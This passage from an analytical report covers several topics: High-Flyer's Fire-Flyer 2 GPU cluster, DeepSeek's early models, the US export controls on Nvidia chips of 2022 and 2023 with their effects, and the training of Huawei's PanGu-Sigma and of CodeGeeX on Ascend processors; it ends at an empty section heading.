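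3FS splits each file into chunks and stores every chunk on a chain of drives. A write has to reach all the drives in the chain, but a read can use any of them, which spreads the load. The main risk was congestion, because dozens of storage servers may send data to the same GPU server at once. Each storage server therefore reads the data from its drives, then requests permission from the receiver before sending it. The receiver limits how many servers can send at the same time. This makes each read slightly slower but keeps total throughput high.

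High-Flyer saved money by running storage and training traffic over the same network. Its engineers gave each kind of traffic its own queue in the switches. They also turned off the network's automatic congestion control because they found no settings that suited both HFReduce (training) and 3FS (storage).

Many users share the cluster by taking turns. When the scheduler needs a job's servers for something else, it sends the job a signal. The job saves the model's parameters and the optimiser's running averages, reports back and stops, then later resumes from the same point. The scheduler assigns whole servers rather than single GPUs, and it allows only one job at a time to span both zones. An and colleagues credit this system with 99% utilisation, meaning that almost every GPU had a job, not that the GPUs ran at 99% of their theoretical peak.

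Long runs also save a checkpoint every five minutes, so a hardware failure destroys at most five minutes of work. This is practical because each server can write more than 10 gibibytes per second to 3FS. By Liu and Jiang's count, a checkpoint takes 12 bytes per parameter, or about 800 gigabytes for a 67-billion-parameter model. Sixty-four servers, each writing 10 gibibytes per second, would save it in a little over a second.

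The paper also contains something rare among Chinese reports of these years, a full year of failure counts. An and colleagues list 12,970 error messages from the GPUs:

| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mostly illegal memory access | 7,114 | 55% |
| Links between GPU pairs | 5,521 | 43% |
| GPU memory | 277 | 2% |
| Uncorrectable GPU failures | 57 | 0.4% |
| Other | 1 | below 0.1% |

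Only a small part of these messages meant that a GPU was broken. Some errors in the software row may have come from faulty memory, so the division is not exact. A separate count, which covers six months from October 2023 and leaves out the pair links, lists 292 faults in memory, GPUs and network connections, or 1.6 a day for the cluster. Of these, 89 were brief network interruptions. If the faults were spread evenly across the cluster, a job on 512 GPUs would have had one about every 12 days.

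The faults that no sensor reported were harder to deal with. The engineers found GPUs that calculated wrongly and memory errors that the built-in error correction missed. These faults made the loss of some models jump and stopped others from learning. The engineers responded with a weekly test that checks every byte of GPU memory, runs large matrix multiplications and takes faulty servers out of service.

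### Why the links between GPU pairs came later

High-Flyer initially built the cluster without NVLink. An and colleagues explain that HFReduce was sufficient at the time and that NVLink would have added cost and reduced stability. When the engineers planned the cluster, popular models such as BERT had fewer than a billion parameters, so they could rely on data parallelism, which needed little beyond a fast all-reduce.

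Large language models changed this, because they need tensor parallelism. A rough calculation for LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from the American company Meta with 40 layers, shows the difference:

- One sequence of 2,048 tokens produces about 21 megabytes of 16-bit numbers per layer. With four all-reduces per layer, two GPUs that share the model each send about 3.4 gigabytes per sequence.
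- Over PCIe, at 27 gigabytes per second, that takes about 0.12 seconds.
- The arithmetic for the same sequence takes about half a second on the two GPUs, so communication would add almost a quarter.
- An NVLink bridge carries 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, and cuts the 0.12 seconds to about 0.01.

When demand for language models grew, High-Flyer added these bridges, small connectors that join two neighbouring cards. They let a pair of GPUs split a layer between them, while a DGX can split one across eight. Engineers on Fire-Flyer 2 had to divide the rest of a large model by pipeline parallelism, with all eight GPUs in a server sending data through a single network card. They reduced the congestion by assigning the eight GPUs to different copies of the model, so that they did not all send at once. The bridges also caused almost all of the 5,521 link errors in the table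 above, about 15 a day.

This history shows that High-Flyer designed the cluster for many small models rather than for language models. Its engineers did leave room for the bridges in the server design, so they had at least considered that they might need them. Liang's remark about GPT-3 may still accurately describe his own thinking in 2021.

### Checking the scaling figures

An and colleagues tested how well two language models scaled on the cluster with the bridges installed. Parallel efficiency is the speed-up divided by the factor by which the number of GPUs grew. The last column is this report's own calculation, which applies the six-operations rule to the batch sizes in the paper. For the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeekMoE-16B, the calculation counts only the roughly 2.8 billion parameters that act on each token.

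| Model | GPUs | Seconds per step | Efficiency in the paper | Efficiency recalculated | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 64 | 64.118 | | | 51% |
| LLaMA-13B | 512 | 9.717 | 91% | 82% | 42% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 40 | 79.615 | | | 32% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 320 | 10.71 | 92.92% | 93% | 30% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 640 | 6.535 | 76.14% | 76% | 24% |

The figures for DeepSeekMoE-16B are correct, but the 91% for LLaMA-13B doesn't match the reported step times. By those times, going from 64 to 512 GPUs made training 6.6 times as fast, which is 82% of the ideal eightfold speedup. For 91%, the step on 512 GPUs would have had to take 8.8 seconds. Either the percentage or one of the times is wrong, and the paper doesn't include enough information to tell which.

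Even the corrected utilisation of 42% on 512 GPUs is good. It is close to the 45% that Inspur's team reported for Yuan 1.0 and not far below the 52% that Narayanan and colleagues reached on a larger cluster with the faster form of the A100. High-Flyer's GPUs were linked by NVLink only in pairs, and every eight shared one network card, so the engineers' software made up for much of the missing hardware on a dense model of this size.

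It did less for the mixture-of-experts model, which depends on all-to-all exchanges. The model's utilisation was much lower from the start and fell to 24% on 640 GPUs. An and colleagues therefore planned their next cluster for mixture-of-experts models and gave every GPU its own network card, as Nvidia's design does.

### DeepSeek and its first models

In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a new, independent research group that would work towards artificial general intelligence. Baptista notes that OpenAI defines this as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks. The group took the name DeepSeek in May. Some of its staff came from High-Flyer, and the fund was one of its backers. Liang told 于 that venture capital firms were hard to win over because they wanted products and a quick return, while he wanted to do research and publish most of the results.

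DeepSeek's main advantage was the computing power it already had. The interview cites a count by the Chinese outlet Caijing Eleven that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs. Yu put the cost of entry for a large-model company at 50 million yuan and the cost of a single training run at about 10 million yuan, a hundredth of what High-Flyer had spent on Fire-Flyer 2.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Type | Training tokens |
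|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | November 2023 | 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion | Dense, for program code | 2 trillion |
| DeepSeek LLM | November 2023 | 7 and 67 billion | Dense, mainly English and Chinese | 2 trillion |
| DeepSeekMoE | January 2024 | 16 billion | Mixture of experts | 2 trillion |

These models were smaller than most of the Chinese flagships of 2021 and 2022 but were trained on far more text. The 67-billion-parameter model had half the parameters of GLM-130B and was trained on five times as many tokens. This followed DeepMind's advice, which Tang's group had lacked the time and GPUs to act on.

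*DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) and *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) both describe two kinds of cluster. One had A100s joined in pairs by bridges, which matches Fire-Flyer 2. The other had H800s, a newer Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, with all eight GPUs in a server linked. Neither paper gives how many GPUs were used, how long the runs took or which model ran on which chips, so Fire-Flyer 2's share of the training of these first models is unknown.

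The data for DeepSeek-Coder came from public code repositories created before February 2023. The team ordered each project's files so that a file came after the ones it depended on, which let the model learn how parts of a program fit together. After filtering, 798 gigabytes of code in 87 programming languages remained, or roughly 270 billion tokens at about three bytes per token. Code made up 87% of the 2 trillion tokens used in training, so the models must have been trained on the same code six or seven times.

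DeepSeek-Coder learned to fill gaps in code as well as predict the next token. In half of the files, Guo and colleagues moved a middle section to the end and trained the model to write it from the code on either side. The method resembles the gap-filling of GLM-130B and suits programmers, who often insert lines into existing code. They chose one half after an experiment with the 1.3-billion-parameter version. When every file had a gap, the model was best at filling gaps but worst at continuing a program from the beginning. Guo and colleagues reported that the 33-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on most of their coding tests, though newer models have long since surpassed it.

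DeepSeekMoE mattered more for what followed. It changed the usual mixture-of-experts layer in two ways:

- It divides each expert into several smaller ones and uses proportionally more of them per token, so the amount of arithmetic stays the same. With 16 experts and two per token, there are 120 possible combinations. With 64 experts of a quarter of the size and eight per token, there are about 4.4 billion, so each expert can specialise more narrowly.
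- It sets aside a few shared experts that process every token. These can hold common knowledge, and the other experts do not all have to learn it.

It also penalises uneven loads during training. Dai and colleagues penalised imbalance between GPUs strongly and imbalance between experts only weakly, because forcing every expert to take the same number of tokens would harm the model.

The team trained small models of different designs on the same 100 billion tokens, a comparison that neither the Wu Dao nor the M6 researchers had made for their trillion-parameter models. A DeepSeekMoE model with 2 billion parameters matched a model in the style of Google's GShard with 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation, and it came close to a dense model with the same total parameters. The 16-billion-parameter version performed about as well as DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model while using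 around 40% of the computation.

### The chips behind DeepSeek's later models

According to Baptista, DeepSeek said it used the H800 and the H20, another Nvidia chip for China, for DeepSeek-V2 (2024) and DeepSeek-V3. An and colleagues write that Fire-Flyer 2 also supported training tasks for the DeepSeek series up to V2, which may refer to experiments and smaller models. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the H800 clusters on which DeepSeek ran V3 and its successor R1 for users. The clusters' network links were twice as fast as Fire-Flyer 2's. During prompt processing, each GPU held nine specialised experts and a copy of the shared one, a combination of expert types that goes back to DeepSeekMoE.

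In 2026 the company moved towards Huawei. In June a Huawei-led team reported that it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to the Shenzhen government, cited by James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from its main body of text, and needs much less computing than that first stage of training. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, notes that Chinese chips ran finished models well but were still weak at training.

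The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people as saying that Liang told investors that using more domestic chips for full training was a major priority, and that he expected Huawei to deliver training chips from the fourth quarter. On 30 September DeepSeek released versions of its software libraries for Ascend. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) see the relationship as an exchange, since DeepSeek could not buy enough computing power and Huawei had no leading laboratory to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. In October, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026) reported that DeepSeek was also influencing the design of Huawei's future chips.

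DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next flagship model, DeepSeek-V5, on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). The report came from the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, which cited several people in the industry (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*). As of December 2026 this remains a plan, and DeepSeek has not published a flagship model trained entirely on Chinese chips.

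How many Nvidia chips DeepSeek has is disputed. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s and kept quiet about them because they would violate US export controls. He offered no evidence, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. DeepSeek's own statements don't resolve the dispute, because the number of chips used for one model reveals little about the total. The 10,000 A100s are much better documented, since High-Flyer described them publicly years before anyone disputed them. In July 2024, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. This suggests that he had fewer than he wanted, but he gave no number.

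## October 2022 to December 2023: US limits on Nvidia chips and how Chinese buyers adapted

Until late August 2022, a Chinese company that was not on the Entity List could buy as many A100s as it could afford, as High-Flyer had done. The US government then told Nvidia that, with immediate effect, it needed a licence to export the A100 or its coming successor, the H100, to China. The order also covered Russia, according to a company filing that SiliconANGLE (2022) quotes. McGregor (2022) reported that Nvidia could lose up to $400 million in sales.

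Six weeks later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security followed these orders with a general rule for fast chips. Buyers and sellers adapted within a few months, and the Bureau tightened the rule a year after issuing it.

### What the October 2022 rule covered

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applied to all of China, so it reached companies such as Baidu and Alibaba that were not on the Entity List. The Bureau justified it by China's use of AI and supercomputers for military planning, weapons design and surveillance. Four parts mattered for training:

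- Exporters needed a licence for any chip above two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for the speed of its links to other chips. This included chips that foreign factories made with US technology, so a Chinese designer could not order an equally fast chip from TSMC instead.
- Suppliers needed a licence for many kinds of chips and computer parts if they were going into a supercomputer in China.
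- Suppliers of chipmaking tools needed a licence to equip Chinese plants that made advanced chips, and American citizens needed one to help those plants.
- The Bureau extended the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. They included seven national supercomputing centres, two Sunway chip designers, SenseTime and iFlytek.

In most cases, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse a licence. The rule's controls on tools took effect on 7 October and those on Americans' work on 12 October, according to a Bureau press release. The chip and supercomputer controls followed on 21 October.

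The rule defined a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about 1,180 cubic metres, or a hall of 400 square metres with a three-metre ceiling. The New Generation Sunway had a peak about 13 times the 64-bit threshold. Large GPU clusters could also qualify. An A100 peaks at 9.7 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic and 19.5 in 32-bit, so a cluster needed about 10,300 A100s to reach either threshold. Fire-Flyer 2, with about 10,000, fell just short.

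Chinese laboratories could keep training on the A100s they already had, but they could not legally buy more. The rule let suppliers repair lawfully exported chips and update their software, except in supercomputers.

### How the processing score worked

The Bureau calculated a chip's score by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

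312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 scored 4,992, 4% above the threshold of 4,800. Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering a chip's score by quoting a different number format. The A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

A chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions and all connections except those to memory. The A100's NVLink connections alone carried exactly 600. The V100, which had been used to train CPM and CogView, scored about 2,000 on computing performance, below the rule's threshold, and could still be sold without a licence.

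### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia made the A800 by slowing the A100's links while keeping its processing speed. The A800 transfers 400 gigabytes per second over NVLink, down from the A100's 600, and another 64 over PCIe, for a total of 464. Nvidia told Reuters that the chip had gone into production in the third quarter of 2022 and could not be programmed to exceed the US limit, according to Euronews (2022). In 2023 Nvidia made the H800 from the much faster H100 in the same way. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were soon using the H800, according to South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*.

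The slower links inside each server mainly affect tensor parallelism, which depends on them. Data parallelism and pipeline parallelism between servers barely slow down, because arithmetic, memory access and the network cards between servers all run at their usual speed.

In GPT-3, for example, each layer produces about 50 megabytes of 16-bit numbers for one sequence of 2,048 tokens. If eight GPUs split every layer and perform four all-reduces per layer, each GPU sends about 34 gigabytes over the 96 layers. The table assumes that the GPUs calculate at 84% of their peak, as the DGX A100 did in An and colleagues' matrix test, and that the links reach their rated speed.

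| GPU | NVLink speed in each direction | Arithmetic | Exchange between GPUs | Total per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 300 GB/s | 1.02 s | 0.11 s | 1.13 s |
| A800 | 200 GB/s | 1.02 s | 0.17 s | 1.19 s |
| H100 | 450 GB/s | 0.32 s | 0.08 s | 0.40 s |
| H800 | 200 GB/s | 0.32 s | 0.17 s | 0.49 s |

The A800 is about 5% slower than the A100 here, and the H800 about 24% slower than the H100. The gap is wider for the H800 because it does arithmetic three times as fast as the A800, so waiting for data takes up more of each step. But the H800 is still more than twice as fast as the A100, which the US had banned in August 2022. From early 2023, Chinese companies could therefore legally buy a better training chip than the banned A100.

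Engineers could also reduce the loss by dividing the work differently. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how DeepSeek did this on H800s for its 2024 model V3. The team did not use tensor parallelism in training. It put eight 400-gigabit network cards in each server to make up for its slower internal links.

The team also changed the model to suit the hardware. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 256 experts, of which each token uses eight. Those eight could be on eight different servers, so DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four, which halved the worst-case network traffic. A token crosses the network once to reach each server, and NVLink, which is about four times as fast as the network, passes it on to the right GPUs there. Sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers halved the traffic in that direction again. In exchange, up to 20 of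 each GPU's 132 processing units handled communication instead of calculating.

### What the large companies bought

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, or about $10,000 each, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion worth of GPUs for 2024 (Malay Mail, 2023). Together, 100,000 A800s have a 16-bit peak of 31 exaflops, ten times that of Fire-Flyer 2.

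Other reports give different amounts. Fortune (2023) cites a Wall Street Journal report that put the orders for 2024 alone at more than $5 billion. TechPowerUp cites a Chinese report that ByteDance alone had ordered $1 billion worth in 2023. That seems inconsistent with the Financial Times total of $1 billion for all four companies, unless the ByteDance figure includes chips for later delivery. Nvidia did not confirm any of these amounts. It told the Chinese news service Yicai that internet companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centres and often order many months ahead (the full reply is in Qian (2023), *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*).

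So some of these orders were normal purchases for the chatbot boom, and some were probably stockpiling before the next rule. The reports do not separate the two. They also count orders, not deliveries, and a large part of the chips due in 2024 never became legal to ship.

### How the October 2023 rule closed the gap

On 17 October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced a tighter rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Bureau had learned that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. As CSET explains, it restricted the A800 and H800 by dropping the condition on link speed. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip. In the rule document the Bureau tells one commenter that it kept the link-speed condition, but the new thresholds do not contain it.

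The Bureau added performance density to prevent a different workaround. With only a limit on the total score, Nvidia could have sold chips half the size of the A100, and buyers could have used twice as many. Density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100 covers 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. Half an A100 would score only 2,496 but have the same density.

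The rule set two levels for data-centre chips:

- A chip needs a licence if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92.
- The exporter must notify the Bureau in advance, and the Bureau can object, if the chip scores 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to 5.92.

The half-sized A100 falls under the first level. The table applies both rules to Nvidia's chips.

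| GPU | Score | Density | NVLink speed, both directions | Licence for China under 2022 rule | Under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 300 GB/s | No | No |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

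Nvidia designed the H20 for the new limits, with a score just below 2,400 and a density just below 3.2. It has 15% of the H100's processing speed but the same link speed, whereas the H800 kept the H100's processing speed and had a slower link. In April 2025 the US began to require a licence for the H20 too.

The 2023 rule also required exporters to get a licence to supply the listed chips to any company with its headquarters or parent in China, even if the chips were going to another country. The Bureau cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. Nvidia (2023) listed the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, among the affected products. It expected no significant short-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was strong.

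Most of the rule was due to take effect on 17 November, and Fortune reported that Nvidia was trying to deliver some 2024 orders before then. On 23 October the government told the company that the limits on its data-centre chips applied immediately (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023). The Bureau wrote that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking tools and supercomputer parts. That rule did not cover the A800 and H800, so buyers had most of a year to buy them.

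### Smuggling and rented chips

Several research groups examined the smuggling of banned chips in 2023, but none had a reliable count. In October, the US think tank IAPS concluded in *AI Chip Smuggling into China* that smuggling was already happening "to a limited extent". The same month, the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, described active underground markets for the chips in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*.

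CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlytek rented access to A100s through cloud providers, that SenseTime was accused of buying through intermediaries, and that smaller businesses used smuggled chips. It also puts the number of restricted chips in China at 40,000 to 50,000. Some of these may not have been smuggled, since High-Flyer alone had bought about 10,000 A100s lawfully.

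The 2022 rule did not clearly stop Chinese companies from renting A100s in data centres outside China, because the exporter did not send a chip to China. In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security was still asking cloud providers to comment on possible rules, including a requirement to check who their customers were.

The larger estimates concern later years. CNAS (2025) extrapolates from known cases to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. The median estimate, about 140,000 chips, would have supplied about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, and the full range of estimates is 1% to 40%. The research group Epoch AI added up allegations of diverted or missing chips to the end of 2025. The total was equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s, about a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally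 or made itself. Epoch AI warns that most of the allegations are unproven and that the total is neither a minimum nor a maximum. Neither estimate shows that smuggling on this scale had begun by 2023.

### Which training runs the 2022 rule affected

Under the 2022 rule, a well-funded Chinese company could still do a training run the size of GPT-3's. In three months, 2,048 H800s running at 40% of their peak perform about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 20 times GPT-3's training computation. Owners of A100 clusters could also keep using them, and GLM-130B had needed only 768 A100s for two months.

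For companies that bought the A800 or H800, the rule made training more expensive and delayed it somewhat. Teams that split layers across GPUs either needed more GPU-hours, perhaps 5% more on the A800 and 25% more on the H800, or had to write software to avoid the increase. These companies also got the H800 after American companies had begun to receive the H100. Smaller buyers may have suffered more from the shortage, since a laboratory without DeepSeek's engineers could not easily redesign its model around the hardware.

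US restrictions came closer to preventing training at the 28 listed organisations, because the foreign direct product rule could block even their purchases of the A800, which TSMC made in Taiwan. This may explain why iFlytek rented chips and SenseTime allegedly bought them through others. The US did not add Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the Entity List until January and March 2025, respectively, so in 2023 they could still buy the same chips as Alibaba.

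The rules also seem to have limited the size of clusters. DeepSeek designed the network that trained V3 for up to 16,384 GPUs but installed just over 2,000. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* attributes this to "policy and regulatory constraints" without specifying them. They may include the end of H800 sales in October 2023 or the rules' definition of a supercomputer, which has a threshold of 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic. An H800 peaks at about 67 teraflops, so about 3,000 of them in one hall would reach that threshold. Either way, the cluster was too small to train a model several times larger in the same time.

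### The dispute over the early effect

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the controls will encourage Chinese companies to develop alternatives and shut American ones out of the market (Fortune, 2025). Some companies and associations made similar points in their comments on the 2022 rule. One wrote that China could probably make the advanced chips it needed for military AI, though slowly and at great cost. The Bureau conceded that Chinese suppliers might fill some gaps, but answered that it had aimed the controls at essential items China did not make itself, and that the most advanced weapons depended on advanced chips.

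Later events partly support Huang's claim. By 2026, DeepSeek was preparing to train its next flagship model on Huawei's Ascend chips. But losing access to TSMC in 2020, two years before the rule on Nvidia's chips, had already given Huawei a strong reason to develop its own supply. The 2022 rule probably brought Huawei more customers, which is a narrower claim than Huang's.

Supporters of the controls expected their effect to grow. One commenter told the Bureau that pressure on China would mount as chips made elsewhere pulled ahead of those Chinese developers could get. This is plausible because GPUs last for years. Fire-Flyer 2 was still running in 2024, so the 2022 ban on new A100s took nothing away from High-Flyer at first. Tang Jie's January 2026 warning of a widening gap is weaker evidence because it concerned models, not export controls.

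Sales figures suggest that the second rule had a much larger effect than the first. China once provided as much as 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In February 2024, after the first full quarter under the new limits, Nvidia's finance chief put the share at a "mid-single-digit percentage", according to Fortune (2024). On that quarter's data-centre revenue of about $18 billion, the difference between 25% and 5% is about $3.7 billion. China's share would have fallen somewhat anyway because demand in other countries was growing so quickly, and part of the remaining drop came from buyers having already stocked up on A800s and H800s.

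## 2022 to 2023: training on Ascend clusters and supercomputers under the tighter rules

While China's internet companies were ordering A800s, the laboratories closest to Huawei kept training on Ascend 910s that TSMC had delivered before the September 2020 cut-off. Huawei published its largest model of the period, PanGu-Sigma, in March 2023. It has 1.085 trillion parameters, and the team trained it for about 100 days on 512 Ascend 910s, a quarter of the number used at the start of the PanGu-alpha run.

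### How Huawei grew PanGu-Sigma from an older model

Ren, Zhou and colleagues started from the 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-alpha and kept its 40 layers and its width of 5,120. In the lower 32 layers every token still uses the same parameters. In the top eight, the team replaced the feed-forward matrices with 640 experts per layer and started each expert as a copy of the matrices that PanGu-alpha had already learned for that layer. These copies make up almost the whole model:

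8 layers × 640 experts × 2 × 5,120 × 20,480 ≈ 1.074 trillion

The other parameters come to about 11 billion, which gives the announced total. Each token uses one expert per layer, so only about 13 billion parameters act on it, the same number as in the original model.

The team trained on 329 billion tokens sorted into 40 domains, each with 16 experts of its own in every layer. Four main domains (Chinese, English, a mixture of the two, and program code) had 75 to 78 billion tokens each. The other 36, which included 26 more languages, finance, law and poetry, shared about 25 billion. An expert in a main domain therefore processed about 4.8 billion tokens on average, and one in a small domain about 43 million. The small domains had 576 of the 640 experts in each layer, so about 970 billion of the model's parameters were trained on very little text and probably stayed close to their initial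 copied values.

### Routing tokens without a gate

Ren, Zhou and colleagues replaced the usual trained gate with a fixed table, a method they call random routed experts:

1. Each training sequence carries a domain label, such as "code". The label selects that domain's 16 experts.
2. The program looks up the token in a table, which assigns it to one of the 16. The program fills the table at random before training, separately for each layer and domain, and never changes it.

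In Java code, for example, the token "return" might always go to expert 5 in one layer and expert 12 in the next. In an English news story, it goes to the English experts.

Tokens are routed only to their domain's 16 experts, which shortens the all-to-all exchanges. Developers can also extract one domain as a sub-model of about 38 billion parameters and run it alone, as the team did for its tests. But the table assigns tokens without regard to context, so "bank" goes to the same expert whether the sentence is about rivers or money. It also gives each expert an equal number of vocabulary entries, not an equal amount of text. If a comma makes up 5% of the tokens in a domain, the expert that handles commas gets about 1.75 times the average load. The team did not test whether a trained gate would have produced a better model.

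### Keeping unused experts in CPU memory

At 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs 17.4 terabytes of memory before counting activations, but 512 Ascend processors with 32 gigabytes each have only 16.4 terabytes in total. Ren, Zhou and colleagues estimated that a normal run would need more than 32 terabytes and more than 1,000 processors. They instead kept the optimiser's running averages in the servers' main memory and ran the updates on the CPUs.

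This made the model fit but slowed training badly, because every step had to move a trillion parameters between the CPUs and the Ascends. The team's remedy was to leave the experts that a step does not use where they are:

1. The program works out which experts the current tokens need.
2. The CPUs send only those experts to the Ascends, as 16-bit numbers.
3. The Ascends run the forward and backward passes and return the gradients.
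4. The CPUs update only the experts that took part.

Each processor held parts of ten experts per layer, all from different domains. If it worked on one domain at a time, it needed only one of the ten, so traffic fell to about a tenth.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues measured 69,905 tokens per second and reported a 6.3-fold gain over a baseline that they describe inconsistently. They identify it as a conventional mixture-of-experts model of the same size in their introduction, but as PanGu-Sigma itself, trained from CPU memory without the selective loading, in their system chapter and chart. The second description is more specific and therefore more believable. Either way, the baseline ran at about 11,100 tokens per second, and the run would have taken 343 days at that speed.

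The six-operations rule, applied to 13 billion active parameters, puts even the faster version at about 5.5 petaflops, or 4% of the cluster's 16-bit peak.

This speed does not explain the 100-day duration either. At 69,905 tokens per second, 329 billion tokens would take 54 days. Training probably took longer partly because the team activated all 40 domains in the second stage, which left fewer experts to skip. Failures and restarts may account for some of the rest. Each saved copy of the model took up 10 terabytes, and training crashed when all the servers uploaded their parts at once and overloaded the network, so the engineers staggered the uploads. The learning-rate schedule lists 180,000 steps of decay, but the stated batch size implies about 627,000 steps in total.

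### PanGu-Sigma's results

The team compared the Chinese sub-model with PanGu-alpha and with Baidu's dense ERNIE 3.0 Titan on 16 Chinese datasets, giving the models no examples. In the introduction they write that PanGu-Sigma outperformed both models over the 16 tasks. Their results show that it beat Titan on 11. Splitting the scores by type of test shows where the lead came from:

| Average score (0 to 100) | PanGu-alpha 13B | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | PanGu-Sigma |
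|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 datasets | 48.6 | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| Four tests of restoring missing words or sentences | 49.4 | 70.7 | 85.5 |
| The other 12 datasets | 48.3 | 57.3 | 57.6 |

Outside those four tests, PanGu-Sigma performed as well as the unfinished Titan, a respectable result for a model that used a twentieth as many parameters per token.

On eight English tests, PanGu-Sigma averaged 64.6 and the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 57.2, but GPT-3 scored higher on six of them. PanGu-Sigma's average was higher largely because GPT-3 scored zero on a yes-or-no test where PanGu-Sigma scored 50.8, about what guessing would give. PanGu-Sigma solved 26.8% of a set of short Python problems. PanGu-Coder, a 2.6-billion-parameter Huawei model trained on far more Python, solved 25.4%.

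So the trillion-parameter model was not clearly better than much smaller models. But the run showed that 512 old processors could train a model too large to fit in their memory. Huawei published the method but did not release the model.

### CodeGeeX and the work of speeding up an Ascend

A better-documented case is CodeGeeX, the 13-billion-parameter programming model that Tang Jie's group at Tsinghua trained with Zhipu AI and Huawei. Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023) report in *CodeGeeX* that they used 1,536 Ascend 910s from April to June 2022 to process 850 billion tokens of code in 23 languages. They write that they met "numerous unknown technical and engineering challenges" because Ascend and MindSpore were new compared with Nvidia's GPUs and software.

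Much of the lost speed came from small operations. An accelerator runs a model as a series of operators, such as a matrix multiplication or an addition, and each one must load its data and write back its result. The CodeGeeX team fused common pairs, so that the chip performs a multiplication and the following addition in one step. They also replaced a standard function with an approximation that suited the Ascend, and used MindSpore's tuning tool to select among versions of each operator.

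| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences per step | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Seconds per step | 15 | 10 |
| Tokens per day | 24.2 billion | 54.3 billion |
| Utilisation, by the six-operations rule | about 6% | about 12% |

Zheng and colleagues describe this as a 224% improvement and a threefold gain per processor. Their figures show a gain of 124%, or 2.24 times the earlier speed. Each processor did handle about three times as many tokens per second as in the PanGu-Sigma run. The chip was the same and about as many parameters acted on each token, so the difference is a fair measure of how much traffic to the CPUs slowed PanGu-Sigma.

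Training on 850 billion tokens would have taken 16 days at the tuned speed and 35 days at the original speed. The run took two months, so for much of that time the machine was training more slowly or not at all. Zheng and colleagues do not explain the gap. They released the model's parameters in September 2022, along with a version for Nvidia GPUs.

### The clusters of 2023

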